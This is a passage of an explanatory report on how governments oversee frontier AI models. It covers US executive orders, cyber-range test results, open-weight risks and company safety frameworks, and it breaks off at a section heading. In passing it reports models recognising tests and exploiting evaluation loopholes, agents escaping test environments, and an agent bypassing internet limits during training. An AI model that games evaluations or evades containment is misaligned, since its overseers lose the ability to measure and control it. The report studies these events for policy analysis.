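# Government oversight of frontier AI models as a strategic technology

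## What does it mean for a government to oversee a frontier AI model?

Governments oversee frontier AI models, the most capable artificial intelligence models, by finding out what they can do and influencing who gets to use them. This oversight ranges from a company's promise to show an agency its test results to a law that forbids release without a permit. Until recently, the companies that built these models decided for themselves when one was ready for the public. By 2026, the best models could find long-overlooked flaws in important software, and some governments, especially the United States government, began to treat a release as a matter of national security.

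An AI model is a computer program that learns from data instead of following hand-written rules. It stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of the program affect one another. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from summarising a document to writing code, and a frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, uses much the same definition. Because this definition is relative, a model can drop behind the frontier within a year or two and still be as dangerous as it was. People drafting rules therefore need a more stable measure, such as the computing power used in training or a score on a test. The US government has chosen a test, and it applies the term "covered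 frontier model" to a model whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

A model also differs from the system built around it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that adds a chat window, web access and other components. Filters that catch dangerous requests are often part of the system, so anyone who has the model's weights can run it without them.

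### The life of a model

A developer first trains the model. In pre-training, it feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, it refines the result, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a project of that size is hard to hide. A government can track chip sales and data-centre construction, require developers to report large training runs, or restrict the supply of chips. But it cannot yet know what the model will be able to do, because some abilities emerge unexpectedly in training and even the developer discovers them only by testing. An authority that halted a training run would therefore be acting on a forecast of the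 model's abilities. The size of the run is also a poorer guide to those abilities than it used to be, because recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use.

Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model. It can begin before anyone outside the company has heard of the finished model, and may include using it to write code and run experiments for its successor. Rules triggered by a model's release don't cover this stage. Outsiders know only what the developer volunteers or the law requires it to report, unless an embedded evaluator (an outside examiner with access close to an employee's) works on the premises.

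Testing overlaps with both of these stages. Developers run evaluations, which are structured assessments of what a model can do and how it behaves; a hacking evaluation might ask it to break into a practice network. A government body can run tests of its own if the developer lets it in, and much depends on how far in. An examiner who reaches the model only through the public product may be measuring its filters. There is a further difficulty that access does not cure: Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so that a dangerous capability could pass unnoticed. A reassuring result is therefore weaker evidence than an alarming one. (The alarming one at least shows that the capability exists.)

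Some models then go to trusted partners, which are organisations that get access before the public, usually to repair weaknesses the model could exploit. Anthropic, a leading US developer, announced in April 2026 that it would give its Mythos model to selected partners first so that they could harden their defences, as CBS News reported in *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*. A government can help to choose the partners, or be one. It can also still halt the rollout at this stage without much disruption, because few people have the model and the developer can cut them off.

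Once a model is generally available, paying customers and the public use it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The weights stay on computers the developer controls, so the developer can log requests, close accounts, fix faults and switch the model off. A government with authority over the developer can therefore make it do the same. But switching off a model does not undo an attack already carried out with its help, or affect a second model that a rival has trained on the first one's answers, a technique called distillation.

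### Why open weights cannot be recalled

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it without further contact with the developer. A developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close it again, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The developer can no longer see how people use the model, so it cannot spot a pattern of abuse or trace an incident to its source. If it discovers a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but downstream developers have to choose to adopt it.

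Safeguards inside the weights do not solve the problem, because a malicious user can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new data, and then share the altered copy with many others. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken the safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues therefore conclude that developers should set the capability level that triggers caution lower for an open release than for a closed one. This conclusion is notable because Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models itself, developed the framework jointly with Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety.

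They also point out that the largest models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, so the risk of misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. This is some reassurance about petty criminals, but less about hostile states. Openness also has benefits. Independent researchers can check a developer's claims, hospitals or ministries can keep sensitive data on site, and defenders can adapt a model to their own networks without depending on a handful of suppliers. However one weighs these points, a government that wants a say in a model's release needs it before publication. Afterwards it can order websites to take the files down or forbid cloud companies to run them, but the copies people already hold will still work.

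### Access, judgement and the power to block

Public debate about oversight tends to conflate a government's access to a model, its judgement of the model and its power to block the model's release. Access means that officials can use or inspect the model. Judgement means that somebody applies a standard and reaches a conclusion, for example that the model is too capable of hacking power stations to be sold to the public. Blocking is the legal power to prevent or end a release.

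A government can have access to a model, judge it, or have the power to block it without having the other two. When a foreign company publishes its model's weights, every government can access and judge the model, but none can block it. An emergency order can stop a model before anyone has settled what standard it failed. Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), separates all three. Developers may volunteer access for up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency judges whether the model crosses the classified threshold. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance.

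So even if a model crosses the threshold, the order gives no official the power to keep it off the market. Developers also don't have to submit their models. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. A government may still restrict a model without a blocking power in the order. The same briefing notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

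A government can also block a model informally. If developers wait for an agency's approval that no law requires, because they fear the consequences of releasing without it, the result is de facto licensing. This may keep a dangerous model off the market as effectively as a statute would. But a company that disagrees has no formal decision to challenge, and the public has none to read. This is one reason the legitimacy of oversight is a separate question from its effectiveness.

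### The instruments, from light to heavy

Governments have a fairly standard set of tools for hazardous technologies, and proposals for AI draw on most of them. In rough order of intrusiveness:

1. Voluntary commitments: developers promise to test, report on or limit their models, and only reputation and political pressure hold them to it.
2. Disclosure duties: the law makes a developer publish or file documents, such as its safety framework, the written policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards.
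3. Incident reporting: a developer must tell an authority when a model has failed, or someone has misused it, in a potentially harmful way.
4. Audits: an examiner checks whether the developer does what its own policies, or the law, say it should.
5. Pre-release review: a government or its delegate examines a model before release, with or without power to stop it.
6. Emergency orders: a government uses powers meant for urgent threats to suspend or restrict a particular model.
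7. Licensing: a developer may not release a model, or may not operate at all, without official permission.
8. State ownership: the government owns the developer or the model and decides on release itself.

The ordering is rough because much depends on how each tool is designed. An audit by an examiner whom the developer picks and pays may reveal less than a well-drafted duty to disclose. Voluntary promises can also come to shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them, as the law firm Arnold & Porter observes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). American policy has stopped short of licensing. Before the June executive order, some officials spoke of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but the order expressly rules out that model, as Lennett (2026) points out in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

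### The main bodies and developers

In the United States, the Commerce Department houses the civilian testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities. Until autumn 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its formal home may matter less than it did, because former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*). The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department (currently also called the Department of War), collects foreign signals intelligence and decides which models count as covered. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland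 Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and local utilities, defend theirs.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. The Associated Press puts its annual budget at about eight times the $10 million of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

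Most of the companies at or near the frontier are American: OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta, and SpaceX (Grok). The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), and Z.AI (GLM). They have published the weights of many of their models, so neither the US nor the Chinese government can recall those models.

### US policy from 2023 to December 2026

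In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House that included testing their models before release. President Biden went further on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ computing operations and the results of their safety tests. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies still decided whether to release their models. In August 2024 a new institute at the Commerce Department, the forerunner of CAISI, reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover all frontier companies or make the testing public.

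President Trump revoked the Biden order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the reporting duty, but the institute continued under a new name. On 11 December 2025, according to the administration's page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, he signed another order for a single national policy framework, aimed at state laws that the administration regarded as obstacles.

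Federal oversight returned with Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Officials finalised the order's voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits. The same day he ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which is why CAISSI has a double S. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that in early October he created a Super Intelligence Force of four senior officials under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and gave it 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play.

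On 3 December the administration met the accord's signatories and set deadlines for some of their promises. Each signatory is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). As of 4 December 2026, federal review of a model before release still depends on the developer's consent. Congress may revisit that. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and several oversight bills will already be drafted when they take control in January.

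## Are advanced AI models of strategic significance?

Executive Order 14409 has the National Security Agency examine certain AI models, a step no government takes for spreadsheets or video games. This makes sense only if the models are strategic. A model is strategic, and not just important, if access to it, denial of it or loss of control over it changes what states can do to one another.

Access to a model would matter if it let a state do something it could not do before, such as break into a rival's power grid. Denial would matter if a state without the model had no good substitute. Loss of control, which includes theft, leaks and a model acting against its developer's instructions, would matter if the harm was large enough to affect a country's security. A model can be very useful to an army without meeting any of these conditions, as word processors are.

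Richards and Arrington (2026) say in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* that advanced AI systems have crossed a threshold from commercial software to technologies viewed as strategic national assets. This seems to describe how governments now behave, but the evidence that the models are in fact strategically important is much better in some domains than in others.

### Breaking into computer networks

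The best evidence concerns hacking. UK AISI measures how well models hack by having them attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an attack of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. The model starts with a foothold in the network and works alone. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

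UK AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the cyber range in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later version also completed a second range that every earlier model had failed to finish. Because the same model can improve this much without a change of name, a government that examines a model only once may soon be relying on an outdated result.

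The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI believes hacking skills increasingly come as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer can't easily build a first-rate programming assistant that is bad at hacking, and any state whose companies reach the frontier will get offensive cyber capability whether or not it sought it.

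The Last Ones is an easy target because its designers planted an attack route, it has no defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, but the institute could not say how the model would perform against well-defended ones.

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results from a harder cyber range, a network with stronger security controls and no planted route, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened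 cyber range* (2026).

That is a big step from April, though the test still favoured the attacker. UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The machines ran automated protection, but no security team was monitoring them, and one standard protection was off for technical reasons. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than intended. The fictional company ran everything on its own premises, which few real organisations do.

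Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on cyber defence, warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, Help Net Security reports. He also noted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. This matters strategically because a hostile state can attack less well-defended targets, such as hospitals, town halls and suppliers.

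Models are also improving quickly, although the pace is becoming hard to measure. UK AISI estimates how long self-contained hacking tasks would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. UK AISI does not know whether the two models are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Only six of its tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can no longer measure how much further such a model could go.

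OpenAI has reached a similar view of its own product. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capability, only seven months after it first treated a model as High, the level below. The 2025 version of its safety framework reserved the Critical level for models that could, for instance, find and exploit flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

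Results from an outside evaluator are more mixed. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 63% on the easy challenges, up from 14% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% on the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite.

AI models' recent improvement is clearer in building attacks on known software flaws than in finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test the building of such attacks, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. In May 2026, 21 large organisations that had been using the model to check their own code for flaws recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. However, they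 may have searched harder, because Anthropic had put up to $100 million of free use into the effort. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Earlier AI tools had apparently found most of curl's other flaws.

So in cyber, the models come close to meeting the definition through access alone. A state with the best model can attack more targets, more cheaply and with fewer skilled people. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that the first mover's advantage is significant but temporary. A state that gets the best model early can fix its own software before others attack it, or plant something in a rival's systems to deter the rival later, and both effects could outlast its lead.

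### Biology

The possible harm is worse in biology, but the evidence is weaker. The fear is that a model could help someone make a pathogen or toxin that they could not make otherwise. Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so for ChatGPT agent that July, because neither could rule out that its model would meaningfully help novices do this.

The findings from 2026 are stronger but still partial. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but the company judged that the model had not crossed its higher threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. These are a developer's judgements about its own model, and outsiders can't easily check them, partly because publishing the details would be dangerous.

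The best public experiment, however, did not find that language models helped novices with such work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or the internet alone for laboratory tasks that together simulated the process of producing a virus. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference easily explained by chance.

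The trial is valuable because it tested people doing laboratory work, whereas most studies test models on written questions. But very few people in either group finished (about four and five, based on the percentages), so a real benefit could have gone undetected. The group with models also did slightly better on most individual tasks. The models dated from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with a 2026 model.

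The trial's results for novices are also weak evidence about states, because a government that wants a biological weapon can hire trained scientists. Anthropic's finding about well-resourced actors is more relevant, but it does not show that a model gives a state's experts something decisive that they lack. Novices still matter, because every country's security would change if small groups could do what once took a state laboratory. The trial gives no sign that this had happened by mid-2025. The evidence on biology is a good reason for careful safeguards and more trials, but it does not yet establish that the models are strategically significant.

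### Military and intelligence use

Armed forces and intelligence agencies want advanced AI models. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These contracts show demand, but they are weak evidence that the models change outcomes.

The best-documented uses are in espionage, and they overlap with the cyber evidence. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported the first large spying campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. By mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country, according to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). Booz Allen is a defence contractor, and its report urges the United States to speed up work on both attack and defence, so it has a stake in the conclusion. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack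 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that attackers using AI recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The article does not identify the attackers or say how much the AI helped.

The British government has been trying out frontier models in its own cyber defence. It observes in *When AI leaves the lab* that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use. Classified networks cannot call a commercial service over the internet, so they need models that run on their own hardware. For this reason, an article in War on the Rocks argues that policymakers should treat American open-weight models as a defence asset. On this view, a slightly weaker model that a soldier can run offline may matter more strategically than the best one in a company's data centre.

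There is little public evidence about military uses of frontier models beyond cyber. No open study shows that a frontier model has improved targeting, planning or intelligence assessments enough to shift the balance between two states. Secrecy explains part of this lack of evidence, and the effect may be real, but outsiders who have to decide now should treat it as plausible but unproven.

### AI that does AI research

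The argument with the most far-reaching consequences is that AI models could speed up AI research. A lead in technology normally shrinks as rivals copy it, but if each model helped developers build the next one faster, a small lead might grow. A state six months behind could then fall years behind, and access to the leading model would matter more than anything that model could do in a single cyberattack.

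Developers report that AI already does much of their work. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude accounted for over 80% of its merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, though humans still supervised that work and the ratings came from Anthropic's own models. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the research priorities.

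These figures do not show a self-sustaining loop, in which AI keeps improving AI at a rising pace without more help from humans. Help Net Security reported in September that, in OpenAI's measurements, a person still had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents handled all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that deciding what is worth trying and judging whether it worked are harder to automate than writing the code.

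One would also expect a working loop to show up in the overall rate of progress. Epoch AI's general index of model capabilities did speed up in 2024, but since then it has risen at a roughly constant rate, about 14 points a year on data to September 2026. (A company might keep its best model to itself, in which case the index would miss it for a while.)

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but consider it less clear how much this will accelerate capabilities or create severe risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September 2026, writing that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The two views are compatible if "recursive self-improvement" covers any use of AI to build better AI. The important case for states is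 the narrower one, in which the gains compound, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

### Is AI a normal technology?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case against treating AI as exceptional. It distinguishes inventing a method from building products with it, and both from adoption by people and organisations. Laboratories can invent methods quickly, but the later stages depend on staff training, regulation, liability and the redesign of work, which change slowly. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to rebuild them around it. If AI follows the same course, a six-month lead in models gives a country very little advantage, since its rivals will have an equivalent model before any of them has made much use of it.

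They also doubt that keeping the technology from others will work, and would rather make society resilient to misuse. They point out that better tools for finding software flaws have tended to help defenders, so restricting such tools could backfire.

Their later statements narrow the disagreement. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that "normal" does not mean the effects will be small or predictable. They then wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters of very rapid change. Both camps expect AI to be at least as important as the internet and want governments to build the capacity to track the industry. One can therefore accept the normal-technology view and still favour a good deal of oversight.

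The diffusion argument is persuasive for the economy and for most military uses. An army has to buy the system, train people to use it, and learn when to trust it. Hacking is different because an attacker needs no regulator's approval and no reorganised workforce, and one success may be enough. Defenders do depend on diffusion, because thousands of separate organisations have to install the fixes. If organisations change as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor think, attackers will keep their advantage for longer.

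Attackers still face obstacles. They have to get past a model's safeguards, or find a model without any, and then act faster than network defenders. Sceptics quoted by Epoch AI noted that the launch of GPT-5.5 brought no cyber catastrophe. In June 2026, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that models capable of serious cyber exploitation were months from wide availability, and outside experts replied that the threat was not entirely new. The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*, which reports the exchange, agrees with the experts but says the speed and potential volume of attacks have changed. That seems right, because an attack that any competent team could already carry out becomes a different problem for a state when many more people can attempt it regularly.

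### How long does a lead last?

A second objection concerns open-weight models. If anyone can download a model nearly as good as a frontier model a few months later, no state has an exclusive advantage, and denying others access to the frontier model achieves little.

Estimates of the delay vary with the yardstick:

| Who reports it | What they compare | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, 2025 | Cyber capability, internal tests | 6 to 10 months |
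| UK AISI, 2026, via The Decoder | Cyber performance | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, 2026, via The Decoder | The Last Ones | About 7 months |
| NCSC, December 2026, citing UK AISI | Open-weight releases against the frontier | 4 to 6 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Leading closed US models against open-weight rivals | Just over 4 months |

The 2026 test results come from The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, and the Mozilla estimate comes from Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. UK AISI cautions that its finding does not predict whether open models will make jumps like the recent ones by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

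China's Moonshot AI released the open model Kimi K3 in July 2026. CAISI, the US testing centre, examined it with UK AISI and reports that it finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so (CAISI, 2026). On average it reached only step 17, roughly where Claude Opus 4.6 had been in February, while the strongest US models averaged 28.5. In a separate set of 41 tasks on building attacks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, which the leading models achieved in about 20. An open model can thus quickly match a leading model's best result on a test and still be much less reliable. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

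A weaker model that is cheap to run can make up for some of its failures by trying again. The Decoder reports that a full-length run on the range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The objection seriously weakens the idea of a lasting monopoly. It also means that denying access has a limited effect. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shows that Washington regards access as something it can withhold. But if the delay is about half a year, withholding a model only delays foreigners' access to similar capabilities by about that long.

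But a capability can affect the security of states even if no single state owns it. The shorter the lead of frontier models, the sooner criminal groups and small states will have what only a few companies have today. Haigh expects open models with Astra-like cyber skills during 2027. For a government, the lead is best understood as the time available for repairs, and it is short compared with the time official procedures take. The 30 days that the executive order allows for government access would alone use up a sixth to a quarter of a four-to-six-month lead.

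### Who benefits from the warnings?

Developers can benefit when governments call their products dangerous, because this advertises the products and may lead to rules that hurt cheaper competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned US policymakers about Chinese open-weight models, which undercut them on price. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that she finds the timing of the industry's calls for a slower pace "very suspicious", though she believes the companies also have real safety concerns. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, who also spoke to Tom's Hardware, fears that the companies could form a "safety cartel".

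How far the evidence can be trusted depends partly on who produced it. The central cyber results come from a British government institute that does not sell models. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 found a Chinese rival to be well behind, which is not what an assessor trying to exaggerate a foreign threat would report. Security agencies are not disinterested either, since they have budgets to defend. The claims about biology and AI research rely much more on the developers' own reports. Without everything developers have said about themselves, most of the cyber case would remain, but little of the other two.

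### The comparison with nuclear weapons

An article in War on the Rocks (2025) likens AI laboratories to private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs, calling them "sites of strategic national importance" that rival intelligence services already target. The comparison is sound as an argument for better security, since a thief who copies the weights gets the whole model.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in other respects. Nuclear weapons need rare material that inspectors can count, whereas model weights are a file. Unlike warheads, frontier models are used commercially to write software and answer customers, so restricting them disrupts ordinary business every day. A bomb's destructive power is well understood, but even a model's developer is unsure what it can do, and the model becomes less useful as a weapon as defenders patch their systems. No AI model has shown a capacity for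 destruction anywhere near that of a nuclear arsenal.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published by Perry World House, considers whether far more capable AI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive abilities to more people. Its contributors agree that traditional arms control is poorly suited to such AI. Present evidence better supports the view that AI mainly spreads destructive abilities. The models are still strategic in the sense defined above, which does not require them to resemble nuclear weapons.

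### Which domains carry the case?

The case that advanced AI models are strategically significant currently rests mainly on their cyber capabilities. The evidence for these is independent and recent, and states already conduct cyber operations against each other. The risk of losing control of AI systems adds some support, because in 2026 autonomous agents broke out of tests and into real systems. UK AISI described one such agent's conduct as "possible, sustained, and new", while accepting that its own test design had partly enabled it.

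AI research could matter more than cyber, but only if the gains begin to compound. Biology and conventional military use do not yet establish that advanced models are strategically significant, because the evidence that models give practical help in biology is weak and very little about their conventional military use is public.

Governments may not wait for better evidence. In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that nation states have always absorbed technologies that threatened their monopoly on violence, and that they will inevitably do the same with frontier AI. He worries that this will put the models in the hands of intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees. His prediction may well be right, but it doesn't show how much control the evidence justifies.

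The American order fits that evidence fairly well, since its threshold concerns only cyber capability. But a model with ordinary hacking skills could be exceptional at biology or AI research, and the order would not cover it.

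## Can AI companies be trusted to regulate themselves?

Because Executive Order 14409 is narrow and voluntary, the company that builds a frontier model still makes most decisions about its safety. It decides what to test, how bad a result has to be before it matters, and when to release the model. The Trump administration broadly favours this arrangement. On 29 September 2026 the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

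The leading AI developers write rules for themselves, and some invite outsiders to check them. But the developers may not keep these rules when doing so becomes expensive.

### The case for self-regulation

The people who trained a model usually know it better than anyone else. They know what went into it and how it behaved during training, and they can search the logs for signs of abuse. A government examiner who gets the model for 30 days has to start almost from scratch.

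Developers can also act quickly. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, got round the limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that training run and within days announced a much wider pause, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Few regulators could have drafted an order in that time. A company's rules are easier to correct than a statute, too. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. A law that named particular tests would go out of date for the same reason.

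A careless developer also has a lot to lose. Banks and hospitals may not buy from a company whose model has just broken into someone's network, and the victims can sue. The law firm Crowell & Moring observes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that private plaintiffs, state attorneys general, federal regulators and congressional committees are investigating alleged harms more and more aggressively. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, so investors can now also sue the company if it misleads them about its risks.

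These are good reasons to give developers a large part in oversight, but weaker reasons to give them final authority. A company that knows about a danger may not disclose it. A lawsuit comes only after the harm, and the victim has to prove what caused it. No company can pay damages that exceed its worth, so liability is least effective at deterring the largest catastrophes.

### How a safety framework works

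A developer that intends to be careful may be tempted to be less so once it has a finished model, impatient customers and a rival about to launch. It tries to prevent this by setting rules in advance in a safety framework. Under these rules, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further.

OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 edition tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the Critical level if it could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. It also needs them while developing a Critical model, because such a model could do serious damage before anyone outside the company has access. An internal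 advisory group reviews the evidence, and OpenAI's leaders decide. OpenAI may also loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it publicly acknowledges doing so. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company planned to revise these rules.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the same general form, but its thresholds differ. Version 3.0 has four:

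- The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon.
- The model could significantly help expert teams to make novel weapons of this kind, with damage far beyond that of COVID-19.
- People rely on the model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
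- The model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic's working test is whether it could squeeze two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

None of these is about hacking, the area with the best evidence of strategic significance. They don't seem to have required Anthropic to limit Mythos Preview to selected partners. A model can therefore count as dangerous under one company's framework but not another's.

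Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also takes judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a say in who sits on the board. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

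Anthropic has reported lapses in following its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the policy's first year, it finished one set of evaluations three days late, and in others it left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It considered the risk minimal in every case. The lapses seem small, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them, but outsiders had to take its word that there were no others.

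### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

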